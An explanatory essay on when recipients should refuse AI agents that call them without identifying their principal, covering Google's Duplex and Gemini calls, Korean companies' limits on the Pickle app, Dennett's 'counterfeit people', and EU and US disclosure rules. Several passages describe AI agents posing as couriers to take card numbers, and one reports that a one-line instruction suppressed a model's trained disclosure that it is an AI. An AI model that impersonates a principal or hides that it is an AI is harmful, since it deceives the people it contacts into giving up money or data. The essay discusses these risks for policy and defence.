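# When people should refuse to deal with AI agents they cannot identify

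## What an unidentified AI agent is and what refusing it can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task with some independence. Some tasks that people now give agents involve contacting other people, such as booking a table, asking a shop for its prices or moving an appointment. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal, and the person or member of staff it approaches is the recipient. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it acts more directly in the world, towards more distant goals and with less human intervention. A machine that plays the same recorded message to everyone has almost no agency, while a system that rings a restaurant, is told that seven o'clock is full and negotiates for half past has a fair amount.

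Consider one ordinary call. A friendly voice says that a courier could not deliver a parcel this morning and offers Thursday instead. It asks the recipient to confirm the address, then asks for a card number to cover a small redelivery charge. The recipient really is waiting for a parcel. Three things about this call are uncertain, and it is easy to run them together:

1. Is the caller an AI? Disclosure means that the agent says it is one.
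2. Who is its principal? Identification means evidence on this point that the recipient can check.
3. Did the principal authorise this request? Authorisation means evidence that the principal allowed the agent to do this particular thing, such as take a card number. Permission to ring about the parcel is not enough.

### Why one answer does not supply the others

A recipient can know that a caller is an AI and know little else. Scientific American reported that when Google began testing its calling system Duplex with real businesses, the calls opened along the lines of "I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client." This opening discloses that the caller is an AI and names the company whose software is speaking, but it doesn't name the client. Chan and colleagues distinguish the developer, who builds an agent, from the deployer, who runs it and offers it to the public,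 and the user, who gives it instructions. In those tests, Google was both developer and deployer, but the user was the unnamed client.

A recipient can also learn who the principal is without learning whether the caller was a person or a program. Suppose the recipient of the delivery call hangs up, finds the courier's number on a card from last month's parcel and rings it. This is an independent check, which confirms a contact through a number, app or person the recipient already knew and uses no details that the contact supplied. The clerk who answers confirms that the company rang this morning, and books the delivery for Thursday. The recipient now knows that the courier was the principal, and whether a clerk or a program made the first call hardly matters for getting the parcel.

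Authorisation is the least visible of the three. Google's assistant Gemini now places calls for its users, and GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) describes the brief that a user approves beforehand. Gemini shows the number it will ring and the information it will share, and the user can add acceptable alternatives, such as a table at 7:30 if seven is taken. Gemini cannot give a card number, and if the restaurant asks for something outside the plan, it ends the call and reports back. The host cannot see these limits, which appear only on the diner's phone. A host who offers 7:30 and hears "yes" has only the agent's word that the diner would agree. The stakes are low for a dinner booking. In the delivery call, the courier may have told its agent only to settle dates, and the request for a card number could be a model error or the result of tampering. The recipient could ring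 the courier, confirm that the agent was genuine, and still be right to keep the card number private.

It is also sometimes possible to have evidence that a request is permitted without knowing who is making it. If a hotel lets anyone who quotes a booking reference move the booking, the reference is some evidence that the guest approved the change, even though the hotel may not know who is calling or whether the caller is human. The evidence is weak because references leak, and it applies only to the request.

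An AI agent's statement about who it is calling for does not identify it unless the recipient can check the statement. *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026) describes Google's rules for "Call for Me", the version of Gemini's calling feature on Pixel phones. At the start of each call, Gemini says that it is an AI assistant, gives the user's name and warns that it is recording, but any caller could give a name. Call for Me also rings from the user's own number, so a restaurant that already has that number on file can ring it back to check. The number on the screen alone is weaker evidence, because caller ID spoofing can make a false number or name appear on the recipient's phone.

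An AI agent is unidentified if the recipient cannot establish who its principal is, whether or not it says it is an AI. Even an agent that gives a name and a company is unidentified if the recipient has no way to verify either.

### From Duplex to the calling services of 2026

In May 2018, Google engineers Leviathan and Matias announced a system for completing real-world tasks by telephone (*Google Duplex*, 2018). It booked restaurant tables and hair appointments, and it said "um" and "uh". Google said this made it sound natural, but critics called it impersonation. In the demonstration, Duplex did not disclose that it was an AI. In a statement that NDTV carried, Google then promised a product "with disclosure built-in", and the test calls to a hand-picked set of businesses opened with a disclosure. The episode drew much more public attention to whether a caller is an AI than to whom the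 caller serves.

According to GeekRadar, an early Duplex model that had learned to book restaurants needed substantial new examples before it could handle another trade. By 2022 Google was using a general language model on live calls, and the present system works from a written description of the job. In November 2026 Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* announced that these abilities were now part of Tasks, the part of the Gemini app that runs errands. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google made the task mode free that month for what it called "hundreds of millions of people" in six countries. But the phone calls reach only American businesses, and Google does not offer them in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana or Nebraska.

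Other companies sell similar calling services. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) lists Meta's Muse, which calls restaurants, insurers and cable companies for paying subscribers; Grok Bot, which also calls private individuals who have consented; Anthropic's Claude, which can call through outside services; and a start-up called Instinct. Google is exploring calls to users' friends and relatives. If such calls become common, many more recipients will be people at home, without a workplace policy or script to follow.

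### Three kinds of contact

When Gemini calls a restaurant, it acts as a private person's agent dealing with a business's staff. The details it volunteers are mostly about the person it represents, and Google forbids it to share passwords, card details or health information. An agent that falsely claims to represent someone mainly endangers that person, who is not on the call. If a caller persuades a telephone company to cancel a contract or read out an address, the customer whose name the caller used bears the loss. Staff are protecting that customer's interests, so they cannot simply decide to take the risk.

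When a business's agent calls members of the public, the recipient's own data and money are at stake, as in the delivery call. Google has used Duplex this way to collect information for its listings of shops, pharmacies and restaurants. *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reports more than 3 million such updates, as well as more than a million bookings for users. The people who answered the calls for updates were at work rather than at home, but their position was like that of the parcel's owner, because a company had called them unasked for its own purposes. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*, calls now open by saying that an automated system is calling from Google. Those words alone don't tell the recipient whether the call is for a diner or for Google's own maps.

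Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) describes a harsher hypothetical case, in which a debt collector on the telephone knows everything about a person's finances, offers a fixed menu of repayment options and turns out to be a bot. The person might well feel calmer knowing that no human was being hostile, but would still need to know whether the debt and the creditor were genuine before paying anything.

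A scammer's agent can approach either group by posing as one of the honest kinds, such as a courier's agent when it contacts a householder or a customer's assistant when it contacts a company's staff. Phishing means deceiving people by message into giving up information, access or money, and voice phishing means doing so by telephone or other live speech. Chan and colleagues were already citing scams with cloned voices in 2024, and warned that more capable agents could run a whole operation that once needed human time and skill. A scammer can have an agent name a real courier, or admit to being an AI if that makes the call more convincing. This puts the honest courier's agent at a disadvantage, because its call about a parcel and a card number may be word for word the same as a scammer's.

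### What a recipient can decline

Refusal means declining some or all of what a contact asks, and it need not mean hanging up.

The bluntest way to refuse is not to answer. A householder can let an unknown number ring, and a business can opt out of Google's automated calls in advance through its business profile. This spares the recipient from having to think during the call, but it screens out contacts before anyone knows what they are about, including a courier with a real parcel. The Decoder pointed out that opting out of "Ask for Me", an earlier version of Google's service, could put a business at a disadvantage if such calls catch on.

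A recipient who picks up may answer only general questions. A shop, for example, can tell any caller when it closes. Korea's mobile operators do something similar when customers' AI agents call, 안 (2026) reports in *고객님, AI세요?* ("Are you an AI, customer?"), and they phone the account holder directly when identity matters. People at home may find it harder to tell which answers are safe. "Yes, I'm expecting a parcel" sounds like a general answer, but a scammer could use it in the next call, and "I'm out until six" could help a burglar.

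Withholding data or money is more selective. The recipient agrees to a Thursday delivery but refuses to give the card number or the address, pointing out that a courier with a parcel to deliver must already have the address. An honest company loses little by this if it has another way to collect its fee, while a thief who wanted the card number doesn't get it.

A recipient who insists on an independent check postpones the request and may still end up doing everything the caller asked. The check takes a few minutes and some effort, and it requires a known number or app. This is easy with a bank or a regular courier, but much harder when a stranger's assistant calls a restaurant and the restaurant can reach the stranger only through a number the assistant gave.

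The last form of refusal is ending the contact. Owen (2026), in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you*, relays a TechCrunch report that many businesses hang up on AI callers. According to Faisal, a business that wants to stop Google's calls can also say so during one of them. Someone who hangs up, unlike someone who lets the phone ring, has heard the caller and can base the decision on what the caller wanted. But if businesses hang up as soon as they hear the word "automated", honest agents are refused because they disclosed what they are.

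### The five views and the facts that divide them

One view is that recipients should refuse every agent that does not identify itself, because an honest principal can readily supply the evidence. A second is that agents need only say that they are AI, as some laws already require in some settings, and that recipients are justified in refusing those that conceal it. A third is that the person or company behind the agent matters more than the agent itself, so recipients should be able to check who that is and hold them responsible if things go wrong. A fourth is that recipients should judge the request and pay little attention to who is calling. They would tell any caller the opening hours, for example, but would never give a card number on an incoming call. A fifth is that there should be no general rule of refusal, because it would also shut out useful agents and the people who rely on them.

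Actual proposals do not always fit one view. Stanford HAI's "shibboleth rule" would require every autonomous AI to identify itself as an AI when asked, by producing a cryptographic token (a piece of data meant to be hard to forge). The token would also carry a product identifier and, for agents that learn, a fingerprint of their ownership and training history. This would provide disclosure and some identification. But a restaurant could not use the token to find out which diner had sent the agent, and a householder could not use it to find out whether the courier wanted a card number. The proposal itself raises the question of how to stop people from producing tokens fraudulently.

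The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much inconvenience honest callers should bear to protect people whom a scammer might deceive, but much of it is about facts. A duty of disclosure protects people mainly if AI callers comply with it, or if recipients can find out the truth by listening or asking. Agents built to deceive are the least likely to comply. Asking callers to identify themselves helps only if recipients check the answer. If a confident voice and a familiar company name satisfy most people, scammers will supply both, and a rule against anonymous agents will screen out few of them. Judging callers by what they request works to the extent that scammers ask for recognisable things, such as codes, card numbers and transfers. It works badly against a scammer who collects harmless-looking details over several calls.

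Studies of scams usually report a compliance rate, the share of people who did, or said they would do, what the scammer asked. Choosing between the views also requires knowing how often the same people turn away genuine callers. Training that halves the compliance rate but doubles these mistaken refusals might suit a bank's call centre but not a restaurant that depends on telephone bookings.

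## The case for refusing every agent that does not identify itself

People who hold the strictest of the five views would refuse an unidentified agent whatever it asked for, even a shop's opening hours. They can grant that most such calls are harmless, but they argue that harmful calls from untraceable agents continue because enough recipients stay on the line to make calling worthwhile.

An example with invented figures shows how general refusal would make scam calls unprofitable. Suppose each call by a scammer's agent costs 10 cents, and one call in 5,000 brings in $1,000. The average call then earns 20 cents, for a profit of 10 cents. If slightly more than half of all recipients start refusing every unidentified agent, and they are a fair cross-section of the public, average earnings fall below 10 cents and the scammer does better to stop. Each refusal therefore protects other people as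 well as the person who refuses. On this view, a shop assistant who chats with an unknown agent about opening hours may lose nothing, but helps to keep it normal to deal with callers nobody can trace.

On the same figures, if an AI agent brings the cost of a call down to 1 cent, more than 95% of recipients have to refuse before the scammer loses money. The $1,000 comes from the one person in 5,000 who pays, so the scammer loses almost nothing if the people who adopt the rule are the ones who would have spotted the scam anyway. Supporters can reply that someone who is bad at recognising scams can still follow a simple rule never to deal with a caller they can't identify, and that this person's refusal is the one that costs the scammer money.

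### Dennett on counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted the law to keep machines that pose as people out of public life. In *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, an essay for The Atlantic, Dennett (2023) first notes that people have treated counterfeiting money as a very serious crime for as long as money has existed. He then argues that AI has made it possible to counterfeit people, by which he means making programs that can pass for human in many digital settings. He called these counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

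Dennett saw the danger as political. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and whoever controls people's attention can control the people. Counterfeit people are well suited to this because they can exploit fears and anxieties that humans find hard to resist. They could talk citizens into policies and convictions that make those citizens easier to manipulate again. Unlike nuclear bombs, these programs can also reproduce. Dennett did not think teaching people to spot the fakes would be enough. Even if the methods worked for a time, he expected human trust to suffer enormously.

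Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his proposal to outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" ones that somebody else made. He modelled the technical side on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that many photocopiers detect and will not copy. AI output would carry a similar watermark, and the makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts a fake message with a warning. Anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties", and companies would be liable for misuse of their products and of anything those products produced.

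Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, called the essay alarmist. One reader at Daily Nous raised a philosophical objection. Dennett had long held that we may treat a system as having beliefs whenever doing so helps us predict it, so a convincing chatbot would seem to qualify, and he had little ground for calling it a fake. Another reader answered that whether a program has beliefs is a separate question from whether anyone may pass it off as a human. That answer seems right, because a householder who reads a card number to a fake courier loses the money whether or not the program has beliefs.

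Dennett's argument supports general refusal less than it first appears to. He uses "counterfeit person" to mean an AI that passes for human, which excludes an agent that says "I'm an AI assistant" but won't say whom it works for. He also put the burden on makers and distributors and asked little of recipients. He listed mass withdrawal among the harms, warning that we might "simply turn off our attention" and become "passive and ignorant pawns". Refusing every doubtful contact comes close to that withdrawal, unless recipients have some mark showing which contacts are sound.

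The strict view can draw on a comparison with counterfeit money. A shop that accepts doubtful notes because most of them turn out to be good keeps forgery profitable, while refusing them all makes it pointless. But the shop can be strict because the central bank has already paid for the watermark, so nearly every honest customer carries notes that pass the test. Most honest callers have nothing comparable to show, so the case for refusing them depends on whether refusal would push them to get it.

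### Why honest callers would identify themselves

An old result in economics suggests that refusing unidentified agents would lead others to identify themselves. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers who can prove the quality of their product will end up revealing it, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality. In this process, which economists call unravelling, the best sellers reveal their quality first, then the next best, until only the worst stay silent.

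Suppose three kinds of caller are equally common. A courier's agent with a real parcel is worth 10 points to the recipient, a dentist's agent with a reminder is worth 4, and a scammer's agent is worth −8. The recipient gives each caller, say, one minute of attention per point of expected worth, and none if it is below zero.

If nobody identifies themselves, the recipient can only go by the average, which is (10 + 4 − 8) / 3 = 2, so every caller gets two minutes. The courier would get ten minutes by proving who it is, so it does. The average for the remaining silent callers, the dentist and the scammer, is then (4 − 8) / 2 = −2, so the recipient stops listening to silent callers. The dentist now gets nothing but would get four minutes by identifying itself, so it does too. Only the scammer is still silent, so the recipient can infer that a silent caller is worth −8.

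This requires no law or agreement among honest firms. It also answers the objection that refusal punishes innocent callers, since all of them eventually identify themselves. But it works only under conditions that phone calls often don't meet.

Identification must place little burden on callers. Suppose the burden of proving its identity is equivalent to losing five minutes of attention. The courier still benefits from identifying itself, because ten minutes minus five is more than the two it gets by staying silent. The dentist would gain only four minutes before subtracting the burden, so it stays silent and the recipient refuses it along with the scammer. The same happens with any burden between four and eight minutes, and a small business or a private person is more likely than a national courier to be in the dentist's position.

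If the burden of identifying itself rises to nine minutes, the courier stays silent too, because identifying itself would leave it only one of its ten minutes. Every caller, including the scammer, then stays silent and gets two minutes. A firm rule can get the courier to identify itself when unravelling alone cannot. If recipients refuse all silent callers as a matter of policy, the courier gets nothing by staying silent and one minute by identifying itself, so it does, though the dentist remains shut out. This is the best argument for making refusal a general rule and not leaving it to each recipient's estimate.

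The recipient also has to be able to check the claim, so the value of identification depends on how hard it is to forge. If the scammer can say "I'm calling from the courier" and nobody can tell, callers who give the courier's name are worth (10 − 8) / 2 = 1 on average, which is less than the 2 that an anonymous caller was worth at the start. If recipients paid more attention to callers who gave a particular name, scammers would adopt it until recipients had no reason to do so. Once every caller uses the best available name, the average is back at 2 and the recipient learns nothing from the name. An imperfect check still helps. If half of the scammers' forgeries get through, a caller with the courier's credentials is worth (10 − 4) / 1.5 = 4 on average.

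Recipients also have to notice when a caller does not identify itself. Suppose identification is free, but one recipient still gives anonymous callers two minutes out of habit. The courier and the dentist will identify themselves anyway, because doing so gets them ten and four minutes, so only the scammer takes the two minutes. If a quarter of recipients behave like this, the scammer averages half a minute a call, which may be enough when calls cost almost nothing.

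The case also depends on callers who identify themselves getting a better reception. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous AI agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender said its rules barred it from claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked. It also said that it declared itself an AI at the top of everything it posted, and that websites blocked it exactly as they block bots that declare nothing. "Every incentive in that design points toward concealment," the sender wrote. Schneier allowed that a person might have been behind the email, so it is weak evidence of how websites behave.

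The point about incentives holds no matter who wrote the email, though, and it applies to identification as much as to disclosure. A company that pays for a credential and is still refused like everyone else will stop paying. Refusing only unidentified agents gives honest callers a reason to identify themselves, but refusing all agents does not.

### South Korea's limits on customers' agents

In November 2026 four large South Korean companies began to restrict customers' AI agents on their telephone lines. Most of the disputed calls came from Pickle, an app by a Korean start-up in Silicon Valley. Pickle appeared in October and had more than 400,000 monthly users just over 40 days later, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*. A user types a question, Pickle rings the customer centre, and the user can follow the call live or read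 a summary afterwards. Pickle also rings restaurants, and 박 (2026), in *“AI 비서인데요”…모두의 AI 출시 전 등장한 에이전트 피클* ("'I'm an AI assistant'"), reports how it opened a call to one in Seoul. It said that it was an AI and asked about a table for three that evening, but did not name anyone.

The mobile operators SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus, and the internet company Naver, decided not to let such an agent conduct a customer's business. 정 (2026) described the arrangements on 23 November in *이통3사·네이버, AI 에이전트 고객센터 대리 상담 제한* ("Carriers and Naver limit AI agents' calls to customer centres"). At SK Telecom, staff confirm the account holder's contact number with the agent, explain that they will deal with the customer directly, and end the call. An employee then rings the account holder to handle the enquiry. KT and LG Uplus also decline to deal directly with agents when they need to verify identity, and Naver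 refuses agents' requests for customer service. Agents can still get answers to some general questions.

The companies said staff must verify a customer's identity before discussing an account, even if the customer did delegate the call. They added that Korean law doesn't make clear whether an AI agent can count as a lawful representative, and that it would be unclear who was liable if an agent changed a customer's tariff or cancelled a contract against the customer's wishes. They also complained that agents kept other customers waiting by repeating questions or asking needless ones.

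The main obstacle here is proving authorisation. A customer who sends a relative can supply a power of attorney and identity papers, which the carriers accept for some services. 안 reported that no settled procedure lets a company verify what a customer has delegated to an AI. In the terms of the courier example, identification is too hard because nobody issues the document, so companies give the honest agent the same answer as the impostor.

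The carriers' staff know that they are talking to an AI because it says so, either when it introduces itself or when they begin the identity check. The restriction therefore catches agents that disclose what they are. A scammer's agent that claimed to be the customer would face only the identity questions that staff asked long before Pickle existed. SK Telecom's return call is much sounder, provided that staff ring the number in the company's own records and not one that only the agent supplied. It is then an independent check of both identity and authorisation, because the account holder can say what they want. But the customer has to take the very call that Pickle was supposed to spare them. This burdens disabled people more than most, and 이데일리's *통신사·네이버는 상담 제한…장애인 눈·귀 된 AI 비서 ‘피클’의 역설* (2026) ("The paradox of Pickle, eyes and ears for disabled people") took up their case.

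Critics also pointed to an inconsistency. 서 (2026), in *"AI가 AI와 거래하는 시대"…막 오른 AI 에이전트 경제* ("The AI agent economy begins"), asked why customers may not have their own AI talk to companies that answer them with AI. But a customer who calls the number on a phone bill already knows whose machine will answer, while the company does not know whose machine is calling.

Commercial motives are harder to dismiss. *AI 에이전트에 흔들리는 플랫폼 생태계…'데이터 접근권' 약화 우려* ("AI agents shake the platforms"; 현, 2026) reports that Naver and the messaging company Kakao, which both plan their own agents, worry that outside agents will weaken their contact with users and their access to data. Nam reported that SK Telecom was also preparing an agent, for release in December, that would make calls on its users' behalf. These motives don't make the identity problem any less real, but they give the companies less reason to solve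 it for a rival. SK Telecom's own agent, however, may be refused under the same rule when it calls other firms.

The Korean government has so far preferred talks to new rules. On 24 November the Korea Internet & Security Agency advised people to give agents only the permissions a task needs and to approve important actions themselves. The next day Eom Yeol, who heads AI policy at the Ministry of Science and ICT, said the ministry was considering amending the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, to define AI agents and set rules for them. On 4 December the ministry brought the carriers and platforms together with Pickle, OpenAI and Google. 홍 (2026), in *AI에이전트 시대 열린다...정부·업계, 협력 방안 논의* ("Government and industry discuss cooperation on AI agents"), reported that participants favoured cooperation between companies over new regulation while the technology was young. The ministry will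 keep the group going, study foreign cases and survey practice in Korea.

Meanwhile the restrictions spread from telephone lines to websites and apps. The national railway, Korail, barred Pickle and other automated programs from its ticket sales. According to 유 (2026), in *소비자는 편한데, 기업은 난색···'AI 에이전트'에 빗장거는 이유* ("Why companies are bolting the door on AI agents"), Korail cited the load on its system and the risk that ordinary passengers would lose their chance to book. Identification would not remove that risk, since an identified agent could still beat a person to the last seat. 유 added that airlines and financial firms in the United States also restrict access by outside AI. On 2 December nine Korean card companies were due to discuss a joint response to agents that pay on a user's behalf, according to 김 (2026), in *여신협회, 카드사와 'AI 에이전트 피클' 대책 논의한다* ("Card companies to discuss Pickle").

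Naver began limiting Pickle's links to its users' accounts the same day. *피클, 가입자 본인 확인과 권한 위임 범위 파악 어려워* ("Hard to verify Pickle's users and what they delegated"; 서, 2026) reported on 6 December that the online retailer Coupang will instead admit agents that it has approved in advance. Of all the Korean policies, this comes closest to what unravelling requires, because a company can gain entry by identifying itself to Coupang. But approving an agent's developer doesn't show that a particular shopper authorised a particular purchase, and it leaves Coupang free to decide which developers get in.

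## The case for requiring agents to say they are AI

People who hold the second view would let an agent withhold its principal's name provided it says it is an AI, and would have recipients refuse an agent that hides that it is one. This is easier for honest callers, because saying "I'm an AI assistant" takes two seconds and needs no credential. The dentist's agent in the unravelling example, for which identification was too burdensome, could comply as easily as the national courier's.

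The rule is meant to protect people who mistake an AI for a human. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) warn that such people may share sensitive information, trust an AI's advice too much or fall for fraud. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers also expect that if any voice might be a machine, people will gradually become suspicious of every call and message, which is tiring and makes the telephone less useful to everyone.

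Disclosure also has a smaller benefit, even when no one is being scammed. People who think they are talking to a human clerk may hurry to avoid wasting the clerk's time, or feel obliged to explain why a bill is late. If they know the caller is a program, they can take as long as they like, or hang up without being rude to anybody.

### At the start of the contact or on request

Lawmakers can require an agent to announce at the start of every contact that it is an AI, or only to answer truthfully when somebody asks. Under the first rule, the delivery call would open with "This is an automated assistant." Under the second, the agent could discuss the parcel in a warm human voice until the recipient thought to ask whether it was an AI.

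A notice at the start protects people who would never think to ask. Gausen and colleagues, who favour disclosure on request, concede that their proposal can't directly help these people. Their example is kidnapping scams, in which criminals clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom. A frightened parent is unlikely to stop and ask whether the voice is an AI.

People can miss a disclosure made at the start of a call. A host in a noisy restaurant may catch only "a table for three" and then pass the phone to a manager who heard none of it. People also stop noticing announcements they hear all day. A right to a truthful answer about whether the caller is an AI is useful at any point in the call, including when the caller asks for a card number.

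The main argument against a compulsory notice comes from companion and role-play apps, where people choose to talk to an invented character and reminders that it is an AI spoil the experience. Gausen and colleagues give this argument considerable weight. It has little force for an unexpected phone call, because the person called never agreed to talk to an invented character. Lawmakers could impose both duties on agents that contact strangers, with little loss beyond some business for companies when people hang up on an AI.

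### The shibboleth rule

Under Stanford HAI's shibboleth rule, an AI must disclose what it is by producing a cryptographic token when a person or another machine asks. The name comes from the Bible, where a speaker's pronunciation of the word "shibboleth" revealed which side they belonged to. The group wanted a token because a law against deceptive bots needs a definite test, and people can argue over whether a chatty evasion was a lie but not over whether the agent produced a token.

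This test would help a court more than it would help a recipient. A caller that produces a genuine token is an AI, but one that produces nothing may be either a human, who has no token to give, or an agent breaking the rule. The recipient can't tell which, and the breach is discovered only if somebody learns in another way that the caller was a program.

Stanford HAI briefly raised the opposite possibility, that human callers might pretend to be bots to escape blame. The group also left some difficult cases open. An AI crisis counsellor might help people only as long as they believe it is human. It is also hard to say what counts as an autonomous AI when a customer service worker types a few words and a chatbot turns them into fluent paragraphs.

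### Playing a role without claiming to be human

Under "disclosure by design", the developer trains the model to say that it is an AI when someone asks, or attaches a filter that recognises the question and corrects the reply. Even if a business later built a telephone agent on that model and left out every label and announcement, the agent would still disclose that it is an AI when asked. This matters most on the phone, where there is no screen to show a label.

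The developer also needs to know which questions a model must answer truthfully. Gausen and colleagues separate questions about a role from questions about what the system is. A model may answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" or even "Are you my girlfriend?", because an AI can play these roles. They put "Are you a woman?" in the same group, since a persona can have a gender. But no system can be both an AI and a human, so a model must plainly answer no to "Are you a human?" They count an evasive reply, such as "That's kinda deep for me," as a failure.

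The courier's agent may therefore call itself Jane, speak with a Yorkshire accent and say that it handles redeliveries. If the recipient asks "Am I talking to a real person?", it has to say no. This rule is sensible, and a tester can check it by asking the question in many different ways. But the parcel's owner more urgently needs to know whether Jane works for the courier. The made-up name is harmless, but a false claim about her employer may cost the owner money. Even a model trained to admit that it is an AI may have no way to check whether the person who told it "you work for the courier" was lying.

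The team's scheme lets people ask in ordinary words whether they are dealing with an AI. The team also considered a simpler scheme, in which a fixed phrase such as "AI alert" would always make an AI reveal itself. They rejected it because people would have to know the phrase, an English phrase would work badly for people who speak other languages, and attackers would know exactly what to train a model to ignore.

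Gausen and colleagues argue that businesses building on a model could not remove this kind of disclosure. That is still a goal, because in their own tests a one-line instruction suppressed it almost entirely.

### European law since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Lawmakers gave providers of older systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output, but allowed no such delay for Article 50(1).

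The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) contains detailed guidelines, dated 20 July, on the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the July decision settled only their content, and they would apply after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

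Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is an AI no later than the first interaction, and again whenever a person asks about its nature or is likely to be confused about it. On the telephone, the agent must say this in words, because a distinctive tone is not enough by itself. The Commission also rejects vague references to an "assistant". Google's opening from the early Duplex tests, "I'm the Google Assistant", might therefore not comply, because a listener who didn't know the product might take it for a job title. In riskier settings, such as insurance, health advice or contact with elderly people, an agent will probably have to repeat the notice.

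The guidelines cover agents that deal with third parties. If an agent can contact other people while it makes a booking, handles correspondence or negotiates a contract, those people must learn that it is an AI, even if they are answering on behalf of a company. Providers often can't predict whom their agents will encounter, in which case they must instruct the agents to disclose that they are AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

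The guidelines also require agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This goes well beyond the second view, and also beyond the core duty in Article 50(1) to inform people that they are interacting with an AI. The European Commission says the addition is needed for transparency about delegated authority and accountability. A court could decide that the Commission has read too much into the article.

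An agent need not disclose that it is AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". Its examples include coding assistants available only to professional developers, and computer-controlled characters in some single-player video games. General awareness that AI callers exist is not enough. A provider also cannot use the exception if the public it reaches includes people for whom the AI is less obvious, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities. An agent that phones people at home in a natural voice could hardly qualify. A delivery robot with visible mechanical parts has a better claim, but its provider must consider everyone it might meet in the street.

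The Act also exempts AI that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover agent. A few agents could therefore lawfully conceal that they are AI even if every provider obeyed the Act.

The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. If Google extended Gemini's calls to Lisbon, Google would have to make sure that the agent told the restaurant it was AI, and a diner who used the service privately would have no duty to the restaurant under the Act. If a courier used another company's ready-made agent, that company would have the duty, but a courier that built its own agent, or modified someone else's and ran it under its own name, would become a provider itself. The Act also covers providers outside the Union if people use their system's output in the Union.

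The guidelines partly answer the question Stanford HAI left open about mixed systems. A call-centre worker who reads an AI's suggestions and speaks to the customer doesn't have to give the notice. But a company can't avoid the duty just by having a person available to step in.

Putting the duty on providers makes sense because one company's design decision can affect millions of calls. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority.

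### American law

The US federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts automated calls. According to NCLC, a consumer law organisation, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks, ruled on 8 February 2024 that an AI-generated voice on a robocall is an "artificial" voice under the Act. The ruling closed a possible loophole, but it did not require callers to disclose that a voice was AI-generated.

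Under the existing rules, as set out in the Federal Register (2024), a caller who uses an artificial voice needs the recipient's prior consent unless an exemption applies. The caller must also give information at the beginning of the message that identifies who is calling, but doesn't have to mention AI. An agent could obey these rules by naming the courier and still let the recipient believe that Jane is a person.

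In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to disclose this clearly at the beginning of each call. The proposal covered only outgoing calls, so a company could still have an AI answer its phones without saying so. The FCC also asked whether the disclosure would add anything for consumers who already learn who is calling.

The Federal Register also describes a proposed exemption from the consent and identification rules for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use an artificial voice to make calls. Someone who types a sentence for software to read aloud is speaking for themselves, not through an AI agent, but a recipient who hangs up on every synthetic voice would hang up on them too.

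Comments on the proposal closed in October 2024. More than two years later, there is no sign that the FCC has adopted or withdrawn it. The agency has since worked on other parts of the problem. In April, Carr (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, presented a plan to improve what phone companies do before a call goes out, and complained that some do too little to vet their customers. That is closer to identifying who is behind a call than to finding out whether an AI is speaking.

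ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported in October that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked the FCC to loosen the consent rule so that political organisations could call mobile phones with artificial voices without asking first. An FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

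Some states have gone further. In July 2019, California became the first to forbid using a bot to intentionally mislead someone online in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote, according to Stanford HAI. The law is narrower than a general duty to disclose because it applies only when someone intends to mislead and uses the bot for one of those two purposes. It also covers only online contact, so an ordinary telephone call about a parcel would seem to fall outside it.

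Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 used both forms of the duty. Businesses dealing with consumers had to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asked, while members of licensed professions had to disclose it at the start. In 2025 the legislature narrowed both requirements, so that the customer's request had to be clear and unambiguous and the professionals' duty covered only high-risk interactions.

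State rules like these may not last. Roy (2025), in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, reported that the FCC would consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Such a standard could extend disclosure requirements nationwide or weaken them in states that already have them.

### Whether only honest agents would disclose

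A gang that steals card numbers already risks prison, so a fine for failing to say "I'm an AI" is unlikely to deter it. If only honest firms obey the rule, people will hear the disclosure mainly from callers that mean them no harm. They may even assume that any caller that doesn't disclose being an AI must be human.

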